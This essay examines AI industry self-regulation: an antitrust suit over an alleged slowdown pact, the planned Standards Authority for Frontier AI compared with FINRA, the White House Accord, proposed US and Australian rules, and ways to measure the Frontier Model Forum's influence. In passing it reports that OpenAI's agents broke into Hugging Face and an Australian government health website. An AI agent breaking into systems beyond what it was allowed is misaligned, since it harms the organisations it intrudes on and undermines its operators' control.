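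### Asking permission as evidence of guilt

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that there are real dangers, but argue that companies can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

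The complaint relies on public statements and includes no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

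This argument is clever but probably not strong. Praising an essay doesn't commit a company to a schedule, and OpenAI had its own reason to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman's sentence, read in full, is about giving people confidence in AI safety and doesn't mention a slowdown. To win, the subscribers would need to show that the companies agreed on something rather than reached similar conclusions separately.

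Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year. Their loss would be $120 million, the award would be triple that, or $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. The subscribers haven't sued the FMF, whose annual revenue would cover little of such an award.

### What protection do the companies have?

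Companies could once consult the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose participants held no more than 20 percent of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The largest AI developers would almost certainly have exceeded that limit, but the guidelines also explained how officials would assess bigger collaborations.

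The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department announced that it and the FTC were seeking public comments on a replacement, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until they finish, a company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

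Neither guidelines nor a letter would have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Both indicate when the agencies will sue, but judges may disagree and private plaintiffs can still sue. Only a law can give firm protection, and existing laws cover just part of what AI developers want to do.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research. If the participants notify the government, they can also be made to pay only actual damages, not triple. But the Act doesn't cover promises to limit research outside the joint project, unless they are needed to protect confidential information. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a general agreement to slow development.

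In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies whose procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and include due process, appeals and consensus. The protection covers the body but not the participating companies. The FMF would have difficulty qualifying because its board is made up of company representatives and it has no published appeals procedure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust liability, but Congress gave it an expiry date, and it doesn't clearly cover information about a model's knowledge of biology.

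In the European Union, it matters less whether a body is one actor or several, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements between companies and "decisions by associations of undertakings". Even a non-binding FMF recommendation could fall under it. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines favour voluntary standards that any affected company can help write through a transparent procedure. If an association can't pay a fine, the Commission can in some cases collect it from the companies whose representatives took the decision. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust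 Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, planned to invite developers to discuss how the EU could support a slowdown, Fladgate reports.

### Neutral staff, narrower conversations

The risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to make a joint body more independent, even if they otherwise wouldn't want to. Neutral staff can remove the sender's name and any hint of a launch date from a report. They can also check that a brief reflects evidence and isn't an attack on a competitor. Outside members and an appeals procedure would help the body qualify for the 2004 protection and make it harder for an excluded company to argue that its rivals had rigged the result.

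But cautious lawyers also limit what the body can do. Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly and keep making their own decisions. A developer that remains free to ignore a standard is safer in court, but the body that wrote the standard has less influence over that developer. Members also discuss less, as happened at the FMF over countermeasures to the copying of models, and outsiders could easily mistake their silence for disagreement.

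A body could avoid some of these limits by reporting what it finds and leaving the punishment to others, as INPO did at Peach Bottom. It could also work under a regulator. Courts have exempted some stock exchange rules from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them. SAFA couldn't rely on that precedent if it starts without government oversight, as its founders reportedly intend.

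## Would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI be more independent?

SAFA grew out of a plan that did include government oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed a federally supervised standards body resembling FINRA. Frontier developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. Industry would provide most of the funding, but the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would eventually write its own tests, which developers wouldn't see in advance and so couldn't train their models to pass.

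Ten weeks later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to start without the government.

### How the plan lost its regulator

Hassabis had discussed his proposal with nearly every major developer before publishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman called it "thoughtful". Amodei had recently suggested a new agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, but Hassabis considered the two ideas compatible. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

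Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that White House officials were reviewing a proposal based on FINRA within three days of Hassabis's essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Stan reports that officials drafted an executive order but that it didn't win enough support inside the administration.

According to 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If this is right, the three companies are going ahead alone partly because officials asked them to. But the account rests on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's public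 statement of 15 September confirmed only that the three were working on Hassabis's idea.

They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, no established news outlet appears to have reported a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan that could change. Hassabis may now have more time for it. He gave up running Google's AI work in August, remains chair of Google DeepMind, and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

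### What would SAFA do?

李 lists four functions:

1. Support outside testing of models before release.
2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Specify what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made voluntarily.
4. Certify independent auditors and auditing organizations.

The third could matter most. A company that has promised "rigorous outside testing" of its major models could claim to have kept that promise after giving a friendly tester access to a model for a weekend. If SAFA defined rigorous testing as three weeks' access for a certified tester, with the model's safeguards switched off, anyone who knew the dates could check whether the company had complied. The FMF has never set such a requirement, since its technical reports describe what members do without prescribing it. However, SAFA could set the requirement at whatever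 its three founders already do, so a requirement that one of them currently fails would be much better evidence of independence.

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. SAFA could counter this by certifying auditors and withdrawing certification from lenient ones, but it would have to be willing to do so even when the auditor's client was Google or OpenAI.

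The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing. People in the industry doubt that it has enough expertise or money to test increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and some members of the working group want SAFA to add its own tests. SAFA could then contradict a founding company's account of its model, instead of knowing only what the companies, their auditors or CAISI told it. But if SAFA and CAISI both tested models, a developer could choose which verdict to publicize, unless the two bodies agreed beforehand on who tests what.

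The group also hasn't settled who may join or which models count as "frontier". SAFA would develop the benchmarks used to decide this. In a hypothetical scoring from 0 to 100, the founders' best models score 92, 90 and 87, Meta's best scores 81, and the best model from a small open-model developer scores 78.

| Threshold | Developers covered |
|---|---|
| 85 | The three founders |
| 80 | The founders and Meta |
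| 75 | All five |

If review takes 30 days, a threshold of 85 would give Meta a month's advantage over each founder. A threshold of 80 would make Meta wait too, under rules it may have had no part in writing. This gives the founders a commercial reason to lower the threshold. They might also have a reason to keep it high, since Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. Meta and many open-model developers are expected to stay outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later. People will suspect the founders of choosing any threshold to suit themselves, unless it is set by someone with no commercial interest in it.

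### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, licenses them and resolves disputes. Its members' fees pay for this, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The FMF is also a non-profit funded by its members, but FINRA does more, and US securities law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join it. A brokerage can't resign in protest and carry on trading, and one that FINRA expels loses most of its business. FINRA can also impose fines and suspensions, and people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board.

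The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. Firms can also appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The SEC limits FINRA's power over its members, but FINRA would have much less of that power without the law that the SEC administers. Schmitter and Streeck would call the government FINRA's sponsor, because government support lets FINRA offend the firms that fund it.

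This arrangement failed badly in the 1990s. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of its members were dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices moved in steps of an eighth, so avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 with a gap of a quarter, but $125 with a gap of an eighth.

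In August 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had known of signs of misconduct and failed to act on them properly, and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It also agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

The NASD had compulsory members, the power to punish them and a federal agency above it, and it still protected the dealers. Adding these features to SAFA would not guarantee that it stood up to its founders. But the SEC could at least force the NASD to change once the economists had found the problem in recorded price quotations. No comparable record exists for AI, so if SAFA was lenient with a founder, outsiders would probably need the founder's own test results to prove it.

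### What SAFA would lack

The table compares FINRA with what Hassabis proposed, with SAFA as press reports describe it, and with the FMF.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA | FMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages that serve the public | Voluntary review, then compulsory for frontier models in the US market | Not settled | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out | None published |
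| Board | More outsiders than industry representatives | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported | One representative per company |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None at the start | None |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not reported | Mostly members' fees |
| Own checks | Examines firms | Tests models | Undecided | None |

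At its launch, SAFA would have no government supervisor and no law compelling developers to join, whereas FINRA has both, and they keep brokerages from walking away. If OpenAI disliked a ruling, it could leave SAFA. With three members paying equal shares, SAFA would then lose a third of its income, while the FMF would lose about a sixth if OpenAI left it.

The founders could still give SAFA an independent board and a chief executive whom no single company can dismiss. According to 李, the working group has considered well-known people for the top posts. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science and technology office, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of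 the OpenAI Foundation. The group hadn't formally approached everyone on the list.

Rice doesn't need the job, and her resignation would make news around the world, so she could refuse a founder's request more safely than an unknown director could. But the founders would choose from a list they drew up, and they can leave out anyone who seems likely to cause trouble. If a dispute stayed out of the news, the terms on which they can dismiss her would also matter more than her reputation.

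SAFA could publish stricter standards than the FMF without being any more independent. In the earlier bargaining example, the least demanding company's departure broke a deadlock and let the others adopt a stricter standard. By starting without Meta, SAFA's founders may have left out the company most likely to block stricter standards. SAFA's standards could then be stricter even if the founders wrote them entirely themselves, and many people would probably mistake that strictness for independence.

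### Who supports it and who objects

By mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had agreed on the rough outline of a system, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems. They thought the United States should lead it. Their practical argument was that the government had been improvising. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed the wide release of models under pressure from the administration, and Hassabis said case-by-case talks weren't sustainable.

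That is a good argument for a body with government backing, but a weaker one for SAFA as reported, because a pass from SAFA would not bind the officials who took Fable off the market. They could still remove a model whose developer had met every SAFA requirement. The founders would get the predictability they want only if the government agreed to rely on SAFA's judgment.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta argues that no public or private organization should govern AI safety and that each developer should answer for its own products. This position has some merit because a shared standard can give a careless company an excuse when something goes wrong. But it does little for people who never chose the product. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in by OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were, and OpenAI's responsibility for them afterwards didn't prevent the break-in.

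Zuckerberg also signed the White House Accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. So he doesn't seem to oppose every common standard. He may object mainly to standards that three of his competitors write, or he may have accepted the Accord because it can't force Meta to do anything.

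Developers of open models have a more technical reason to worry. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix or withdraw it, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't recall the copies. Hassabis proposed that developers work with the standards body to fix critical vulnerabilities after release. That would be manageable for the founders and nearly impossible for a developer whose model is on thousands of private machines. Such a standard could shut out open models even if nobody intended it to. But the difficulty of recalling an open model is also a good reason to test it carefully before release.

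Hassabis tried to meet this concern by exempting models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and by giving open-source developers a place on the board. The exemption would stop helping smaller developers once their models became good enough to compete. A board seat would be more useful, but the published accounts of SAFA don't mention one. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the large American companies of forming a cartel, wrote that nobody denied the need for rules and that the dispute was over who writes them. Cohere later signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, promising to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This makes Gomez's stated objection more believable. Google, where the idea for SAFA began,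 had not signed.

Other critics think SAFA will serve as a substitute for law. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation isn't enough for AI. One person who had been involved in the FMF's work said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organization, which may not solve the problem. The founders can point out that they asked for federal oversight first, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane has continued to call for government standards and a regulator. Even if they are sincere, a member of Congress with limited time could conclude from SAFA's existence that someone is already dealing with the problem, and move on to another bill.

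### The Accord's deadlines

The White House Accord, which Meta, Nvidia and xAI have already signed, includes some of the same measures as SAFA. Each signatory promised four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's own board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, so two of the FMF's six members are outside the Accord.

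On 3 December the signatories accepted the following dates, according to CNA.

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. By February, anyone should be able to ask Google or Meta for the name of its auditor. But the Accord provides no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply after very different audits.

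SAFA's certification of auditors could fill that gap, but it will probably come too late for the first round. The companies are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of December, when SAFA may not yet exist. SAFA would then have to decide whether firms that its founders had already hired were good enough, so its first certifications could easily become a formality.

The Accord is also an imperfect guide to SAFA's independence because it relies on each company's board to supervise that company. A committee of OpenAI's directors has more power over OpenAI's managers than SAFA would, since directors can replace them. But the committee has no reason to care whether Anthropic's audit is stricter than OpenAI's, and no authority to do anything about the difference.

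### Auditors with a government licence

A stronger alternative would take the choice of auditors away from the industry. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and every frontier developer would have to hire one for regular audits, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. CAISI would also get $100 million a year, which would ease some doubts about its resources.

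The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks, as well as whether the company had followed its own safety plan. A recently passed Illinois bill covered only whether the company had followed its plan. A company with a weak plan could pass an Illinois audit by following it, whereas the federal auditor would be expected to say that the plan was too weak. The draft didn't oblige companies to take the auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

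In exchange, the bill would have banned state laws about the development of AI models for three years, which would have stopped states from strengthening their own rules. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition, Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, and Transformer expected the bill not to pass. A law like this would reduce SAFA's role but could make SAFA more independent in the role it kept. If companies had to pass an audit by a government-licensed firm anyway, they would gain less from pressing SAFA for a lenient standard.

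### Australia's planned regulator

Australia may have a statutory regulator sooner. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, with a new regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that failed to comply would face "significant penalties".

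On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. It called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The review recommended considering compulsory reports with fixed deadlines, but also exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. The FMF had made a similar point in its May brief. Australia hasn't yet said whether its law will include such protections.

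The government has published no draft law or starting date. It still has to define "frontier AI company", as SAFA's working group does, and decide how much access evaluators will get. The regulator would control only access to the Australian market, which a large developer could give up if the rules became too expensive. Its influence would grow if other countries adopted similar rules. The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing regulators.

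| Source of oversight | Who writes the standard | Who approves auditors | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Three developers, perhaps with outsiders | SAFA | Not set out | Planned |
| White House Accord | Each company, with regular joint meetings | Each company | None in law | Signed, first deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Congress, CAISI and the auditors | CAISI | Planned duty to follow the auditor's findings | Draft of June 2026 |
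| Australian regulator | The government | Not settled | "Significant penalties" | Announced, no draft law |

SAFA and a public regulator could also support each other. If Australia accepted evaluations only from auditors that SAFA had certified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not operate there without SAFA's certification system. SAFA would then have a small part of the power over its founders that US securities law gives FINRA over brokers. But the Australian government would first have to trust a body that OpenAI helped set up, and after the intrusion into its health website it would have good reason to choose the auditors itself.

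## How can a researcher measure the influence of such a body?

If all six members follow an FMF recommendation, the FMF may have persuaded them, or they may have written the recommendation to describe what they were already doing. SAFA will raise the same problem if its founders pass every test it sets. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) uses "influence" to mean the ability to shape a decision in line with one's preferences. To measure it, a researcher has to estimate what the companies would have done without the body, which their compliance alone can't show.

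A body can also have influence without having a view of its own. If Anthropic persuades the FMF to recommend a test that Anthropic already runs, and the other five companies then adopt the test, the FMF has influenced them as a forum for Anthropic's position.

Influence on members is the hardest kind to measure, because the members help write the recommendations. To measure influence on governments, a researcher can compare an agency's draft guidance with the final version and see whether the guidance moved towards the FMF's comment. But the six companies also talk to the agency directly, so the researcher needs to know what each of them asked for.

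Influence on outsiders is easier to study, at least for the AI Safety Fund. A researcher could compare the 11 projects that won grants in its second round with those that narrowly missed out. If most of the rejected projects went ahead with other funding, the grants changed little. The comparison would require the reviewers' scores and the names of the unsuccessful applicants, and the FMF has published neither.

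### Three methods and their usual errors

Dür compares three methods researchers have used to study lobbying in the European Union. One, preference attainment, measures how close an outcome is to what a party wanted beforehand. In a version he describes, researchers take the distance between a group's preferred position and a ministry's first position, then subtract the distance between the group's preferred position and the final position.

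Suppose an agency's first draft puts a precaution at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its final guidance puts it at 5. An industry body that asked for 5 scores 3, because the guidance moved 3 points closer to its position. A company that asked for 5 in a private meeting also scores 3, as does a human-rights group that wanted 10, because the distance from its position fell from 8 points to 5. Any of them may have persuaded the agency, or the agency may have changed its mind after an accident.

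Dür therefore expects preference attainment to overestimate influence. The method's main advantage is that it can detect secret lobbying, because the outcome is visible even when the lobbying isn't. But the researcher has to know what each party really wanted, and parties often misstate this for tactical reasons. This problem is worse when measuring the FMF's influence on its own members. If the only record of what the FMF wanted is a text that all six companies approved, their later behaviour will almost inevitably look like a success for the FMF.

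A variant of the method compares the parties in pairs and gives a point to the one whose preference was closer to the outcome. The FMF and its six members would make 21 pairs for every decision. In the example, the human-rights group would lose to the industry body even if the group's campaign caused the agency to change its position. Dür thinks this bias against extreme positions may explain an odd result for the 1992 climate convention, where the United States scored well below the European Union and Japan.

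Researchers can also survey groups about their own influence and that of their rivals, or ask outside experts. This is fairly cheap, and a well-informed person will take account of private meetings that leave no documents. But the answers measure reputation, and people slant them to make influence look larger or smaller than it is. In European trade policy, non-governmental organizations complain that business has far more influence than they do, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organizations.

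The FMF has reason to overstate its influence over safety practices, because its members want something for their fees, and to understate any influence over legislation, because it has promised not to lobby. An interviewer would probably learn more by asking about one text at a time, for example who first proposed the three disclosure tiers for biosafety tests and which companies wanted to change them.

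The third method, process tracing, tests rival explanations of one case against evidence about each step that led to the outcome. The researcher finds out what a group wanted, how it pursued that goal, whom it met, how those people responded, and whether the group was satisfied afterwards. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of business leaders. She argued that the club helped bring about the Single European Act, part of the revival of European integration in the mid-1980s. Her evidence was the club's access to the main decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

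Process tracing tends to underestimate influence. If one step took place in private, the researcher may conclude that it never happened. Some influence also leaves no evidence. Dür points out that the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to a proposed reform, so the farmers may hardly need to lobby. The FMF's staff could likewise drop an idea because they expect Google to object, leaving no objection on record.

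A researcher should also decide beforehand what counts as influence. In one case study, an association of oil companies had helped to prevent a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The study concluded that the association was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the association got what it wanted. Most of what the FMF publishes is technical, so the study's stricter standard would nearly rule out finding it influential from the start.

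Dür recommends combining methods, since preference attainment and process tracing tend to err in opposite directions. For the FMF, a researcher could first use preference attainment to find recommendations that some member had publicly resisted and later followed, and then apply process tracing only to those. The two methods may still give different results for a case, and Dür offers no general rule for resolving the difference.

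### Which members does an association follow?

An association may have plenty of influence over governments and still speak mainly for a few of its members. In *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013), Michael L. Barnett compared the activity of 148 major trade associations over time with profits in their industries. An association that served all its members should respond when the whole industry does badly. Barnett found that spending was unrelated to the industry's overall profitability, but rose when the profitability of its four largest firms fell.

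He concluded that large firms exert control over the associations' agendas and may use them for their own ends. The result can't simply reflect large firms paying more when they can afford it, because spending would then have fallen with their profits. But spending is a crude measure of what an association does. The Intercept's *Business Group Spending on Lobbying in Washington* (2019) describes how vague the tax returns of associations can be. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, reported $15 million for "advocacy consulting", which doesn't show which members wanted the money spent or what they hoped to get for it.

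A more direct approach is to track what happens after a company joins an association's board. In *Who Governs the Business Association?* (2026), Egerod, Libgober and Thieme matched the tax returns of 1,695 American associations with records of companies' directors and lobbying. An association became more likely to lobby after a company that lobbied gained a seat on its board. The increase was greatest when the company was large for its industry and the association's board had low turnover. This is evidence that companies change associations, although a company might join a board because it expects the association to start lobbying anyway.

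Board titles are a less reliable guide to power. Egerod and colleagues recount that in December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable restricted membership to banks with at least $25 billion in assets and two payment networks. Thirty-seven firms had to leave, including the one whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's chairman and would have ranked near the top in a measure of power based on titles.

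Barnett's comparison between an industry's largest firms and the rest can't be applied to the FMF, because all six members are large. A researcher could instead test whether the FMF's choice of subjects follows the troubles of a particular member. This would involve listing each company's security failures and disputes with governments, then checking whether the FMF's next publications dealt with the same subjects more often than expected by chance. The FMF had listed only 30 publications by the end of July 2026, so this test would detect only a very strong pattern.

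### Who said it first?

The FMF's reports and its members' safety frameworks are public, so a researcher can compare their wording and find out which came first. The study could proceed as follows:

1. Collect every FMF publication and every version of each member's framework, including versions the company has since replaced.
2. Break the FMF's texts into specific claims, such as a definition, a threshold or a recommended test, and leave out phrases that anyone might write.
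3. Ask two people who don't know the dates to judge which frameworks contain each claim.
4. Find each claim's first appearance anywhere, including in government guidance and academic papers.
5. Check whether AI companies outside the FMF later adopted the same claims.

Suppose this produces 40 claims, of which 24 appeared first in a member's framework, 9 in an outside source and 7 in an FMF text. The 24 can't be the FMF's own ideas, but if other members adopted them soon after the FMF repeated them, the FMF probably helped spread them. The 7 may be the FMF's own ideas. If members later adopted 4 of the 7 and no outside company adopted any, the FMF is a plausible cause. If outside companies adopted them just as quickly, the FMF may have influenced the whole industry, or everyone may have learned from a source that the researcher missed.

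The timing limits what such a study could find. The FMF introduced its series of technical reports on safety frameworks on 22 April 2025, and all six members had a framework by June, so the reports probably came too late to shape most of the first versions. They could still have influenced revisions, and the FMF's earlier issue briefs could have influenced the first versions.

Publication dates can also mislead, and only drafts would show the true order. An Anthropic employee might bring an unpublished idea to a working group in January. If the FMF publishes it in April and Anthropic adds it to its framework in June, Anthropic will seem to have followed the FMF. Dates can hide the FMF's influence too. If the FMF's staff circulate a draft in January and a member publishes ideas from it in March, the FMF will seem to have copied the member when its report comes out in June.

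Even with the right dates, the study would measure only what companies write in their frameworks. A member can adopt the FMF's definition of a dangerous capability without changing any of its tests, so the researcher would also have to compare the companies' accounts of the model evaluations they ran before and after changing their frameworks.

### What changes when a company joins?

A second study would compare companies that joined the FMF with companies that didn't, before and after the date of joining. Suppose a researcher checks each company for ten safety practices and finds that the joiners' average rose from 3 to 7, while the other companies' average rose from 2 to 5 over the same period. The joiners gained 4 practices and the others gained 3, so the estimated effect of membership is 1 practice, rather than the 4 the researcher would get by looking only at the joiners.

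This estimate is reliable only if the joiners would otherwise have improved as fast as the companies that stayed out. The studies of Responsible Care had the same problem, but they compared thousands of plants. The FMF has two companies to study, Amazon and Meta, and both joined on 20 May 2024.

Amazon and Meta joined the FMF on a date that makes its influence on them hard to measure. The following day, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (Besley, 2024) reported that both had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. Amazon and Meta both had one by June 2025, but the promise in Seoul would explain that at least as well as membership of the FMF.

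A researcher could partly solve this by comparing Amazon and Meta only with companies that signed in Seoul but stayed out of the FMF. The effect of the Seoul commitments would then largely cancel out, provided they affected both groups equally. But Amazon and Meta would still differ from the other companies, because the FMF admits only companies with a proven commitment to safety and so selects members partly on what the study is supposed to measure.

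This could bias the result in either direction. If Amazon and Meta were already improving faster than other companies, the study would count progress they would have made anyway as an effect of the FMF. If they adopted new practices in early 2024 to qualify for membership, their earlier scores would already include those practices, and the study would miss part of the FMF's effect. Newcomers can also change the body they join, as Egerod and colleagues found. If the FMF adjusted its recommendations to suit what Amazon was already doing, Amazon would appear to be following the FMF's lead.

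The small number of companies is itself a problem. Suppose the researcher compares Amazon and Meta with four suitable companies outside the FMF. There are 15 possible pairs among these six companies. Even if Amazon and Meta improved more than all the others, this would happen by chance one time in 15 if membership had no effect and every pair was equally likely to join. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20.

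The FMF plans to open its information-sharing channel to companies outside its membership. If it admitted them at different times and in random order, researchers could get better evidence by comparing companies already admitted with those still waiting. But there may be too few applicants for this to work, and a company that had just suffered an attack might reasonably object to waiting for the sake of an experiment.

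### How much should each piece of evidence count?

No single study will settle whether the FMF is an actor or only a forum, so a researcher has to judge how far each finding should change her mind. She can do this by comparing how likely the finding would be in each case. Hurd's roles can overlap within one organization, so it is best to make this comparison for a single recommendation.

Suppose the researcher initially thinks a recommendation is four times as likely to come from a forum as from an actor. The probability that it comes from an actor is then 20 percent. The table applies this to 5,000 imaginary recommendations, 1,000 from actors and 4,000 from forums. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

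| Finding | Chance if actor | Chance if forum | Cases from actors | Cases from forums | Probability of actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members later adopt the recommendation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 600 | 1,600 | 27% |
| A staff draft predates the members' texts, and a member opposed it | 0.3 | 0.03 | 300 | 120 | 71% |
| Both, if independent | 0.18 | 0.012 | 180 | 48 | 79% |

If companies later adopt a body's recommendation, the probability that the body is an independent actor rises only from 20 to 27 percent. Adoption is only one and a half times as likely with an independent actor as with a forum, because companies that negotiate a recommendation in a forum will often follow it too. An early staff draft that a member opposed is unlikely in either case, but it is ten times as likely with an independent actor, so finding one raises the probability from 20 to 71 percent. A researcher with limited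 time should therefore look for such a draft before counting how many companies complied.

The combined figure of 79 percent assumes that, once we know whether the body is an actor or a forum, neither finding makes the other more or less likely. This may well be false, because the same persuasive staff member might both write an early draft and get the companies to follow it. If later adoption were equally likely for actors and forums once the draft was known, the probability would stay at 71 percent.

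The result also depends heavily on how rare such drafts are in forums. Forum staff might write first drafts routinely, and a member might object to a detail without caring much about it. If the chance of finding such a draft in a forum were 0.1 instead of 0.03, finding one would raise the probability to only 43 percent. The researcher should therefore record what the member objected to, and whether the company gave way or the staff rewrote the passage.

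If she reads a complete set of records and finds no such draft, the probability falls only from 20 to about 15 percent, because most recommendations from independent actors wouldn't involve one either. But if the FMF refuses to show her its records, she has learned nothing about whether the draft exists, and the probability should stay at 20 percent. Dür warns against confusing these two situations in process tracing.

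If a body's independence can come from its procedures, as Gehring and Urbanski argue, a researcher should not only examine staff drafts but also look for a case where the FMF's procedure produced a result that most of its members had initially opposed. That would require a record of what each company wanted before the discussion and how it voted.

### Which records exist, and who can see them?

| Record | What it could show | Public? |
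|---|---|---|
| Published texts and their dates | Who published an idea first | Yes |
| Names of board members | Which companies oversee the FMF | Yes, in its annual report |
| Bylaws | Whether one company can block a text | Not published by the FMF |
| Successive drafts | Who proposed a passage and who changed it | No |
| Minutes and votes | Who objected, and whether the objector lost | No |
| Grant decisions | Whether the staff, outside reviewers or member companies chose the projects | Grantees' names only |

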